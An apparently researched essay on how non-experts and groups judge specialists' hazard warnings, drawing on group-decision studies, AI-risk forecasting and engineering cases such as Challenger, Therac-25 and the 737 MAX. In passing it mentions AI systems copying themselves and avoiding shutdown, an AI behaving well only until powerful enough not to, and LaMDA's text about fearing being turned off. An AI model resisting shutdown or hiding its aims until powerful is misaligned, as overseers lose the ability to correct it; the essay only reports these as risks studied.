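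Credentials help to exclude cranks, but they rarely settle a dispute between insiders. In the argument over missile-defence software, both sides had excellent credentials. Goldman also distinguished being an expert from having a reputation as one. NASA's managers made a related mistake on Columbia when they trusted an authority on heat-resistant tiles about a part of the wing made of a different material. If understanding a hazard takes specialized enough knowledge, there may be no third person who knows enough to assess two experts who disagree about it.

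Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to discount a contractor's assurance that its product is safe. A whistleblower who risks a career by speaking is probably sincere, but that gives less support to the warning, because people who raise false alarms are probably sincere too.

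Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess when it is made may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others do not. Patients judge doctors, and car owners judge mechanics, in much the same way.

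Someone who warns of a rare disaster usually has no track record, and if people heed the warning, the disaster never happens and nobody learns whether it would have. But a specialist can sometimes build a small record in advance by predicting the outcome of a cheap test whose result anyone can understand, and asking the colleagues who disagree to write down their own predictions first. If she is right and they are wrong, they have a reason to take the larger warning seriously even if they cannot follow her analysis. This requires time and a test relevant to the hazard.

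These methods seem to need some of the knowledge the novice lacks, since she has to judge whether a rebuttal answers the point or whether a past success was relevant. Goldman's conclusion was mixed. Still, a manager who asks who examined the evidence and who gains from the answer will probably do better than one who counts how many people take each side.

### What groups do with a fact that few of them know

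Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which everyone can understand the decisive facts but not everyone has them. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate clearly had more good qualities than the others. When every member read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member read only some of the candidate's advantages, although together the members had read all of them. Of those groups, 18% chose the best candidate.

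This arrangement is called a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of it, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had full information. They spent far more time on facts all members already knew. Groups that brought out more of the facts known to only one member tended to decide better.

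Sharing the facts is not always enough, however. People tend to judge new information by whether it fits the preference they started with, so almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly.

A specialist's colleagues may also not see what the missing fact means. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) studied when one correct member can win over a group. One is usually enough on mathematical problems with a demonstrable answer, but a correct member usually needs at least one ally when the answer is harder to prove. One of their conditions for a demonstrable answer is that the members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right one. An expertise gap removes that condition, so a second competent person is very valuable.

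Groups can sometimes work out which member to trust. Bryan Bonner, Michael Baumann and Reeshad Dalal (2002) had groups of three play Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden code from feedback on each guess. The groups gave extra weight to their best player, and even more when the researchers told them who it was. But Mastermind players can see within minutes how well each person is doing. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) had student groups solve maths problems without such feedback, and members rated dominant teammates as more competent than their ability justified. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody proposed.

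Specialists tend to overestimate how clear they are. In an experiment by Elizabeth Newton (1990), people tapped out the rhythm of famous songs and predicted that listeners would recognise about half of them. The listeners recognised 3 of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to do a complex task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time, and prompts designed to correct this did not help them much. People with intermediate experience predicted more accurately. It may therefore be better for a specialist to have a less specialised colleague present the warning, or at least to rehearse it with one.

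Some remedies have shown promise in the laboratory. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups in which someone argued against the favoured option made better decisions than groups that discussed it freely. They also had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) concluded from over 25 years of research that groups need to discuss and process information more intensively and with less bias. A longer meeting that keeps returning to the same shared facts is therefore unlikely to help.

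Student groups in experiments resemble a safety meeting only loosely. The students are often strangers with nothing at stake, deciding from printed facts that the experimenter knows are true. The Lumen Learning textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* cautions that laboratory groups have generally had more information than they would in real life. Engineers often know one another's specialities, which should help, but they also have bosses, customers and schedules, and some of the decisive evidence may not exist yet. On balance, a lone specialist probably has a harder time in a real meeting than in a laboratory one.

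A bigger limitation for managers is that these experiments measure how often groups miss a good warning but not how often they would accept a bad one, because researchers design a hidden profile so that the neglected facts point to the right answer. Where hazards are rare, most warnings may be false even from a good expert, as the earlier calculation showed. A group trained to defer to whoever has an unusual fact would miss fewer dangers but also halt more safe projects.

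### A vote that can find a correct minority

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) devised a way of voting in which a minority's answer can win. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people give it than the group predicted on average. For example, many Americans wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know it is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, so the correct answer gets more votes than the group predicts. Across several kinds of question, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

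Suppose that 30% of a company's staff judge a part unsafe, but staff predict on average that only 15% will. A majority vote would pick "safe", but the surprisingly popular answer is "unsafe", because more staff chose it than the staff predicted.

To see why this might work, suppose the staff all know roughly how the vote would go in either case. If the part is unsafe, 30% will notice a warning sign, and if it is safe, 9% will think they see one. Everyone starts with a 23.5% belief that the part is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, those who see the sign raise this to about 51% and vote "unsafe", while the others lower it to about 19% and vote "safe". Each person predicts that between 9% and 30% will vote "unsafe", depending on how likely they think the danger is. Those who saw the sign predict about 20%, and the others about 13%. If the part is unsafe, the actual vote of 30% exceeds the average prediction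 of 15%, so the method correctly picks "unsafe". If the part is safe, only 9% vote "unsafe", which is below the average prediction of nearly 14%, so the method correctly picks "safe".

Because nobody is certain whether the danger is real, the average prediction of the vote falls between the result expected if it is and the result expected if it isn't. The true answer then gets more votes than people predicted, which makes it "surprisingly popular". This requires staff to vote honestly, to reason roughly as Bayes' rule says, and to share a fairly accurate idea of how often people see danger where there is none. The warning sign must also be more common when the danger is real. If 30% of the staff relied on the same faulty gauge, "unsafe" could be surprisingly popular and wrong.

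In small groups, chance matters a lot. If three people in a group of ten would vote "unsafe" but two of them miss the meeting, the share falls from 30% to one in eight, or 12.5%. That is below the predicted 15%, so the method's answer changes to "safe". A lone warner is a worse problem, because the method can't distinguish the only person who understands the part from a crank. If one person in twenty votes "unsafe" and the group predicted 1% on average, the 5% result counts as surprisingly popular in either case. The method therefore works best when the informed minority includes several people, and helps little when only one person understands the hazard.

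Fear can also distort the result. If only a third of the people who judge the part unsafe dare to vote that way, the "unsafe" vote falls from 30% to 10%. If the group still predicted 15%, the method would give the answer "safe". If people knew how frightened their colleagues were, they would predict a lower share and the method might still work. An anonymous ballot would help, though staff who understood the method could manipulate it by giving false predictions. A surprisingly popular "unsafe" is therefore better treated as a reason to test the part than as proof that it is unsafe.

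### When both sides understand the argument

People can also understand a warning and remain unconvinced. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. All eleven "concerned" participants and two of the eleven sceptics were experts in the field. The other nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events in general.

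Sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to something outside the study, the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4.

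The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. They differed over what kind of evidence to trust. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. Managers who reject a warning can take some comfort from this, because it shows that intelligent people can follow an argument and still reasonably disagree about how far to trust it.

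The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points on average. Still, it would give the sceptics a demonstration instead of a theory, which was the kind of evidence they found most persuasive.

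Academic opponents who attempt such collaborations do not often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated. The AI project was also small, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it may understate how much argument can persuade people with less settled views.

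### What better forecasts of AI progress can settle

Some questions that forecasters disagreed about have been resolved since 2023. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but several were still too low.

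| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
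| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Earlier results were similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

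By Goldman's track-record test, this counts against the superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptical group. His tests also conflict here, because a novice who discounted company leaders for profiting from excitement about AI would have ignored some of the most accurate forecasts of its progress.

However, predicting fast progress is different from predicting danger. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. A sceptic who became certain of this would have reason to raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either side.

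Timing matters more for AI far beyond human ability in every domain, which the sceptics expected much later. If a sceptic had given such AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and thought that all the risk came from it, becoming certain that it would arrive would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1.2%. That increase would probably justify much more precaution, but 1.2% is still far below 20%, because the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

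Forecasters' records on other subjects do not settle whether a warning is real either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about near-term events. The institute was still waiting for later questions to resolve before it could tell whether good medium-term forecasters hold different views on existential risk.

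Some writers think the tests exaggerate how much AI has changed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that predictions of rapid improvement were right but asks where the economic upheaval is. Todd agrees that there had been no large effects on employment or GDP by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. Neither point shows that AI is safe, because a system could be dangerous before it had much effect on the economy.

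To judge a warning, a non-expert needs a track record of predictions about harm, and no such record can exist for extinction. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) observes that forecasters normally test a prediction by setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't work if everyone might be dead by then. Harford describes a project that asks AI forecasters about disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The forecast chance that AI would kill roughly a billion people was under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how well they do on more unusual ones.

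Outsiders can check predictions about small disasters early enough for the results to be useful. If people who expect serious harm from AI keep predicting smaller accidents correctly, outsiders will have a better reason to trust them than they have now. But outsiders might learn little from these accidents about an AI system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

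## Cases in which a warning was not understood, and what changed that

Disputes about hardware such as seals, trains and radiation machines usually end sooner than disputes about extinction, because the hardware eventually works or fails. Some of these disputes ended only after people had died, while in others somebody found a way to show the hazard to people who could not follow the reasoning.

### The Challenger data

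Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on charts, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that if Thiokol's engineers had shown NASA a scatterplot of O-ring damage against temperature for each earlier shuttle flight, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". The charts they faxed to NASA gave temperatures for only two of those flights, the cold one of January 1985 and the warm one of October 1985, and hot gas had passed a seal on both. In the scatterplot Tufte drew, the January flight had a damage score of 11 and the October flight a score of 4.

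The most informative dots are the flights without damage. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, which plots the record with and without them. The seven flights with damage in the joints between segments form a rough U, with trouble at 53°F and again at 75°F, so temperature seems not to matter. But on all sixteen undamaged flights the joints were at 66°F or above. Damage therefore occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the nineteen warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. (This slightly exaggerates the evidence, because it picks the dividing line after looking at the data.)

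Dalal and his co-authors estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the 13% is an extrapolation and could be well off. Still, NASA had asked Boisjoly for this kind of number, and he could not give one.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at past launches, along with much other data, and received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because a ring warms up slowly. At the January 1985 launch, the air was at 64°F and the rings were at about 53°F. They argued that Tufte's chart mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures.

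They also thought that he had plotted the wrong effect. His score combined several kinds of damage, including erosion of the rings, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The grease supported that fear, since it was black after the cold flight but only light grey, over a much shorter arc, after the warm one. On this reading, the two flights together showed that the seals could leak even on a warm day but leaked more when cold, so the October flight did not count against the engineers. The engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, but NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during the redesign. Having lost that argument, they asked only that NASA not fly at a lower temperature than it had before.

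Robison and colleagues are defending one of their co-authors, and they concede that the presentation was flawed. They also report some evidence against the engineers' warning, since four test motors had fired successfully on the ground with their rings at 47°F to 50°F. But they are right on the main charge, because Tufte blamed the engineers for not using data that nobody had given them. (Dalal and his co-authors write that the plot of seven flights played an important role in the teleconference, which is hard to reconcile with charts that gave only two temperatures.) Tufte's statistical point still applies to NASA and Thiokol as organisations, which had a year after the cold flight to compile the data.

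The chart might not have persuaded NASA. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". Most people remember a much simpler demonstration. At a televised hearing in February 1986, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in a glass of ice water, and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. Thompson's bench test had measured the same effect more precisely a year earlier, but it received much less attention.

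Boisjoly was right about the mechanism, but the accident alone doesn't prove that he was right about the decision, because, as TU Delft points out, a reasonable risk can also end badly. If the true chance of failure was 13%, the joints would have held 87 times in 100, and his warning would have looked like a false alarm even though his advice was just as good. The 24 successful flights that Mulloy cited were also weaker evidence than they sounded, because a shuttle that failed on one flight in ten would still have an 8% chance of completing 24 in a row.

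### The BART train-control system

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) planned to run automatically controlled trains around San Francisco at up to 80 miles an hour. Westinghouse was building the control system under the supervision of a consortium of engineering firms. Holger Hjortsvang, a BART engineer who had spent ten months with Westinghouse's computer group, thought that neither BART nor the consortium was set up to check the work. From April 1969 he wrote five memos to his superiors. He predicted that in full operation a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer, and Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer who monitored the installation, had similar worries. According to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* (1973), managers gave Blankenzee vague answers and warned him not to become a troublemaker.

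Late in 1971 the three engineers took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Friedlander reports that Hjortsvang later called this a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and that he had thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public. Helix told the press. At a public meeting in February 1972, a consultant presented the engineers' case to the board and the contractors defended their work. The board backed management by ten votes to two, or eight to two in another account. Board members who could not judge the engineering had to choose between experts, and they chose the larger and better-known firms. They could have delayed the vote until someone with no stake in the project had examined the system. About a week after the vote, management worked out who had talked to Helix and dismissed all three engineers.

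On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train sped up when it should have slowed down and ran past the end of the station at Fremont, hurting several people. Friedlander, in *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, attributes the accident to a crystal oscillator in the speed control, while Unger's later *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* attributes it to a short circuit in a transistor.

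The Fremont crash is weaker evidence for Hjortsvang's warning than Unger suggests, because Hjortsvang had predicted failures that would stop trains, whereas this train failed to stop. Better evidence came from people who examined the system. Two members of the California Society of Professional Engineers reviewed the complaints and found them essentially correct. A panel of three distinguished engineers, working for the state senate, later found the train control below standard. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* recommended a more organised approach to safety, which was close to what Hjortsvang had thought was missing.

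The BART engineers were largely right. In 1975 BART was installing a $1.3 million backup for the system that kept trains apart, though IEEE Spectrum reported that Westinghouse still called the backup unnecessary. The engineers had also damaged their credibility by falsely telling management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. Such a lie is especially harmful to specialists who need others to take a technical claim partly on trust. Unger counts it among the reasons the engineers settled their lawsuit, for a reported $75,000.

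### The Therac-25

The hospital staff who warned about the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, knew less about the equipment than the manufacturer that rejected their warning. In January 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), about a patient with striped reddening on her hip. The staff had looked for other causes, even X-raying her heating pad to compare the pattern of its wires. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have overdosed her. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had modified the machine a few months earlier in response to an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, note that the hospital could not investigate further and, having heard of no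 other cases, had no reason to.

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, corrected it and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when it paused. The patient felt something like an electric shock and pounded on the door. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months after the treatment.

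AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly said an overdose was impossible. They suggested an electrical fault, which an independent firm then ruled out. The centre returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, Malfunction 54 appeared again, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

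Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, took the machine out of use and sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After many attempts they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the mode during that time, one part of the software moved the equipment into position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Practice had made the operator fast enough to trigger the fault, which AECL's testers typed too slowly to see.

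Hager practised until he could produce the malfunction at will, then measured the dose. His first reading was 804 rads, but the instrument had reached its limit, so he adjusted it and found more than 4,000. AECL called the next day to say it could not reproduce the error. Hager told the company to type faster, and it soon measured 25,000 rads on its own machine. His written instructions survive in Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator*. In one paragraph, they list the keys to press and the readings that will follow, so a reader can check the claim without knowing the software.

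Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same error in an older model, the Therac-20. Its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using it, and Borger traced this to the unusual ways they edited the settings. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits, so the error was only a nuisance. Comparing the two machines helps show that the danger came from relying on software alone.

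Hager was right. Reproducing a fault proves that it exists, but gives little indication of how many others there are. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that a machine is safe once its known errors are fixed. In January 1987, a different software error caused another overdose at Yakima.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hardly anyone at Boeing understood the whole of a hazard in the 737 MAX, though several people each understood part of it. The aircraft was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the tail's stabiliser. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This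 happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its 2020 report on the aircraft, traced where the knowledge had been.

| Who | What they knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A Boeing test pilot, 2012 | In a simulator, taking more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS was "catastrophic" | Boeing did not tell the regulator, airlines or pilots |
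| A Boeing employee authorised to act for the regulator, 2016 | MCAS might activate repeatedly or respond to faulty sensor data | Colleagues did not fully investigate, and the employee did not tell the regulator |
| The chief project engineer | He approved the design of MCAS | He did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight | Cutting power to the stabiliser stopped the problem | The captain did not record this in the maintenance log |

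A panel of aviation authorities thought that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, was also too poorly informed about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, 2019). The panel found that Boeing had not presented MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Boeing had designed the software for one manoeuvre at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), the panel asked whether poor communication had helped to keep anyone from examining the consequences. It also noted that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

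Bad luck explains only part of this. Notes of a 2013 meeting at Boeing record a worry that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean more certification and training. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators as new. Both can be true, because an engineer can know that a system exists without knowing what it does when a sensor fails.

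The concerns raised in 2016 turned out to be central to both crashes. A better explanation by any one of these people would probably not have been enough, because each lacked facts that someone else had. They needed somebody whose job was to ask what the whole aircraft would do if the sensor gave a false reading, and who could have tested it in a simulator with pilots who knew nothing about MCAS. The night before the Lion Air crash, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do in flight, and the next crew might have known it too if the log had included one more line.

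### The Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer of the 59-storey Citicorp Center in New York, which stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners to leave room for a church. In 1978, the year after it opened, a student's question led him to recheck how the tower would behave in quartering winds, which strike a corner and push on two sides at once. According to Joe Morgenstern's 1995 article in *The New Yorker*, LeMessurier found that these winds increased the load on some braces by 40%. He had specified welded joints, which might have withstood the extra load, but his office had approved cheaper bolted ones, and in some of those the load rose by 160%. Using wind-tunnel data from Alan Davenport, a leading expert on wind, he estimated that a storm likely to occur once in 16 years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that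 damped its swaying.

Nobody had seen this earlier because different people knew different parts of the problem. The building code required calculations only for winds blowing straight at a side, and the engineers who approved the bolts had not considered quartering winds, which blow at a corner. Diane Hartley, a student at Princeton, had calculated that quartering winds caused larger stresses, but she accepted an assurance from LeMessurier's firm that the building was strong enough. It is still unclear whether her question was the one that reached him.

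LeMessurier's own warning met very little resistance. He was the authority on the building and was admitting a mistake that could have ended his career, so nobody had much reason to suspect his motives. Citicorp consulted another prominent engineer, Leslie Robertson, and welders worked at night for much of that autumn to cover more than 200 joints with steel plates. The public, including people who lived where the tower could have fallen, did not learn how serious the danger had seemed until Morgenstern's article was published.

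The danger may have been smaller than LeMessurier thought, though the story has become a standard example of an engineer doing the right thing. In 2019 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used modern methods to reanalyse the wind loads on a building of this kind. They found that quartering winds were not the threat he had calculated, and suggested re-examining the original design to see whether the repairs had been necessary.

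If they are right, this famous warning was at least partly a false alarm, even though everyone believed it. The repairs would still have been justified. A storm expected once in 16 years has about a 6% chance of arriving in any one year. Even if the true chance of collapse had been only one in 1,000 a year, it would have added up to about 5% over 50 years, and a repair costing a few million dollars would be cheap protection for a skyscraper in the middle of Manhattan. But the fact that everyone quickly agreed in 1978 was not evidence that the 16-year figure was correct, because Citicorp's managers could not check the analysis any better than BART's board could have.

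### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language. The model produced text about its rights and a fear of being turned off, and Lemoine came to think that he was talking to a person. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, with transcripts of their conversations.

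According to The Washington Post, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the company's head of responsible innovation, looked into the claim and rejected it. Google put Lemoine on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then went public, and the company dismissed him in July.

Unlike the managers who overruled Boisjoly, the colleagues who rejected Lemoine's warning probably understood the evidence better than he did. LaMDA had learned to continue text by training on large amounts of human writing and conversation, in which people often describe fears and feelings. Such a model would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so the transcripts were very weak evidence that it did. Lemoine's questions were also leading. In one, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether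 that was true.

The writer Janelle Shane offered a check that anyone could follow. She put much the same question to another language model, GPT-3, but replaced "sentient" with "a squirrel". GPT-3 agreed, and went on to describe its life as a squirrel. This shows that a model's fluent yes to a leading question is poor evidence that the answer is true, though it does not rule out that a language model could be sentient.

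Lemoine was very probably wrong, but nobody could prove it the way Hager proved AECL wrong, because scientists have no agreed test for sentience. The philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the possibility seriously, put the chance that language models of that period were conscious at under 10%. Google's reviewers worked for the company, and outsiders could not examine LaMDA freely, which weakened the review. Lemoine told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. His case would have been stronger if he had said, before running them, what result would change his mind.

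### Making a hazard checkable

Reproducing the fault is the most persuasive method when possible, because colleagues don't have to trust the expert. Hager could do it safely by firing the beam at an instrument instead of a patient. When the whole system is too dangerous or expensive to test, a specialist can sometimes test the part in dispute, as Feynman did with the rubber. The exact conditions matter. The centre at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident, and AECL found nothing in a day of tests, but neither was much evidence of safety if nobody had edited the settings quickly. A tester who fails to reproduce a fault should be able to show that they repeated what the operator did.

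A prediction helps when the fault is intermittent. Hjortsvang forecast a stoppage every three and a half hours, which a board member with a watch could have checked. Suppose that stoppages occur at random and that managers had expected only one every 100 hours. A trial of ten and a half hours would have had about a 5% chance of passing without a stoppage if Hjortsvang was right, and about a 90% chance if the managers were right. A trial without a stoppage would therefore have multiplied the odds in the managers' favour by about 18. But his prediction was about the system in full operation, with passengers already on board, so a dated prediction about a rehearsal would have been more useful.

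An independent second analysis works best if the reviewer starts from the raw evidence rather than the expert's conclusion. Borger had his own machine, and the senate's panel at BART had no part in the contract. Choosing such a reviewer can be difficult. Some officers of the California engineers' society accused the members who had investigated BART of unethical conduct, citing a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the investigators.

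Writing a warning down seldom persuades anyone at the time. Hjortsvang's five memos did not, and neither did Boisjoly's letter to Lund. A record is still worth making because it prevents later disputes about who knew what and informs people the expert will never meet, such as the next crew of an aircraft. The most useful records include what the expert observed, what they inferred, and how confident they were. Colleagues can also point to such a record if the expert later exaggerates what they predicted.

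Finally, a specialist can ask for a test instead of asking to be believed. A manager who thinks the hazard is unlikely can agree to a cheap test without admitting anything. Dalal and his co-authors asked what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe, and a specialist should ask colleagues the same question before a deadline. If they name a result, the dispute is then about how to get it. If they say that nothing would count, the specialist can take the warning to someone else. The specialist should also say what result would change their own mind. Boisjoly, for example, could have offered to withdraw his objection if a full-size joint sealed repeatedly at 30°F.

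This approach depends on someone agreeing to pay for the test. Engineers working on the Columbia shuttle, for example, asked for photographs and did not get them. A request is harder to refuse if it states what the test will cost, how long it will take, and which decision depends on the result.

### The bias in famous cases

These cases make experts who warn of danger look more reliable than they are. Suppose that organisations reject 1,000 warnings, of which only 50 are about real hazards, and that half of those hazards cause an accident. Investigators and journalists will then write about 25 experts who were right. They will rarely write about the 950 false alarms, because no accident follows. If five false alarms become famous for some other reason, as Lemoine's did, 25 of the 30 well-known warnings (83%) will have been correct, compared with 5% of all the rejected warnings.

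Investigations are also biased because they work backwards from the accident. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX. Anyone who searches them already knowing that one sensor caused two crashes will find the people who worried about that sensor. The same files may well contain worries about parts that have never failed, and a manager in 2016 would have had to decide which worries to act on.

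The methods look more effective than they are for the same reason. Hager's long effort to reproduce Malfunction 54 is famous because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the physicists who spent weeks trying to reproduce a fault that did not exist. A fairer sample would start with warnings logged when they were made, such as the differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and follow all of them, whatever the outcome.

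## What happens to people who report, and whether reporting works

Famous cases also distort what people believe happens to those who report, because many people can name a whistleblower who lost a career and hardly anyone has heard of an engineer whose manager thanked her and fixed the fault. A specialist deciding whether to report a hazard needs to know how common each outcome is and how often a report changes anything.

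### How often employers retaliate

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Each case took one and a half to three hours of research, mostly in interviews and news reports, to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing, the report and its consequences.

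Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range because it was unclear from the sources whether three of them did. Harassment was the most common form (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting hurt the person's career in about half the cases but helped it in at least 17%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them lost it.

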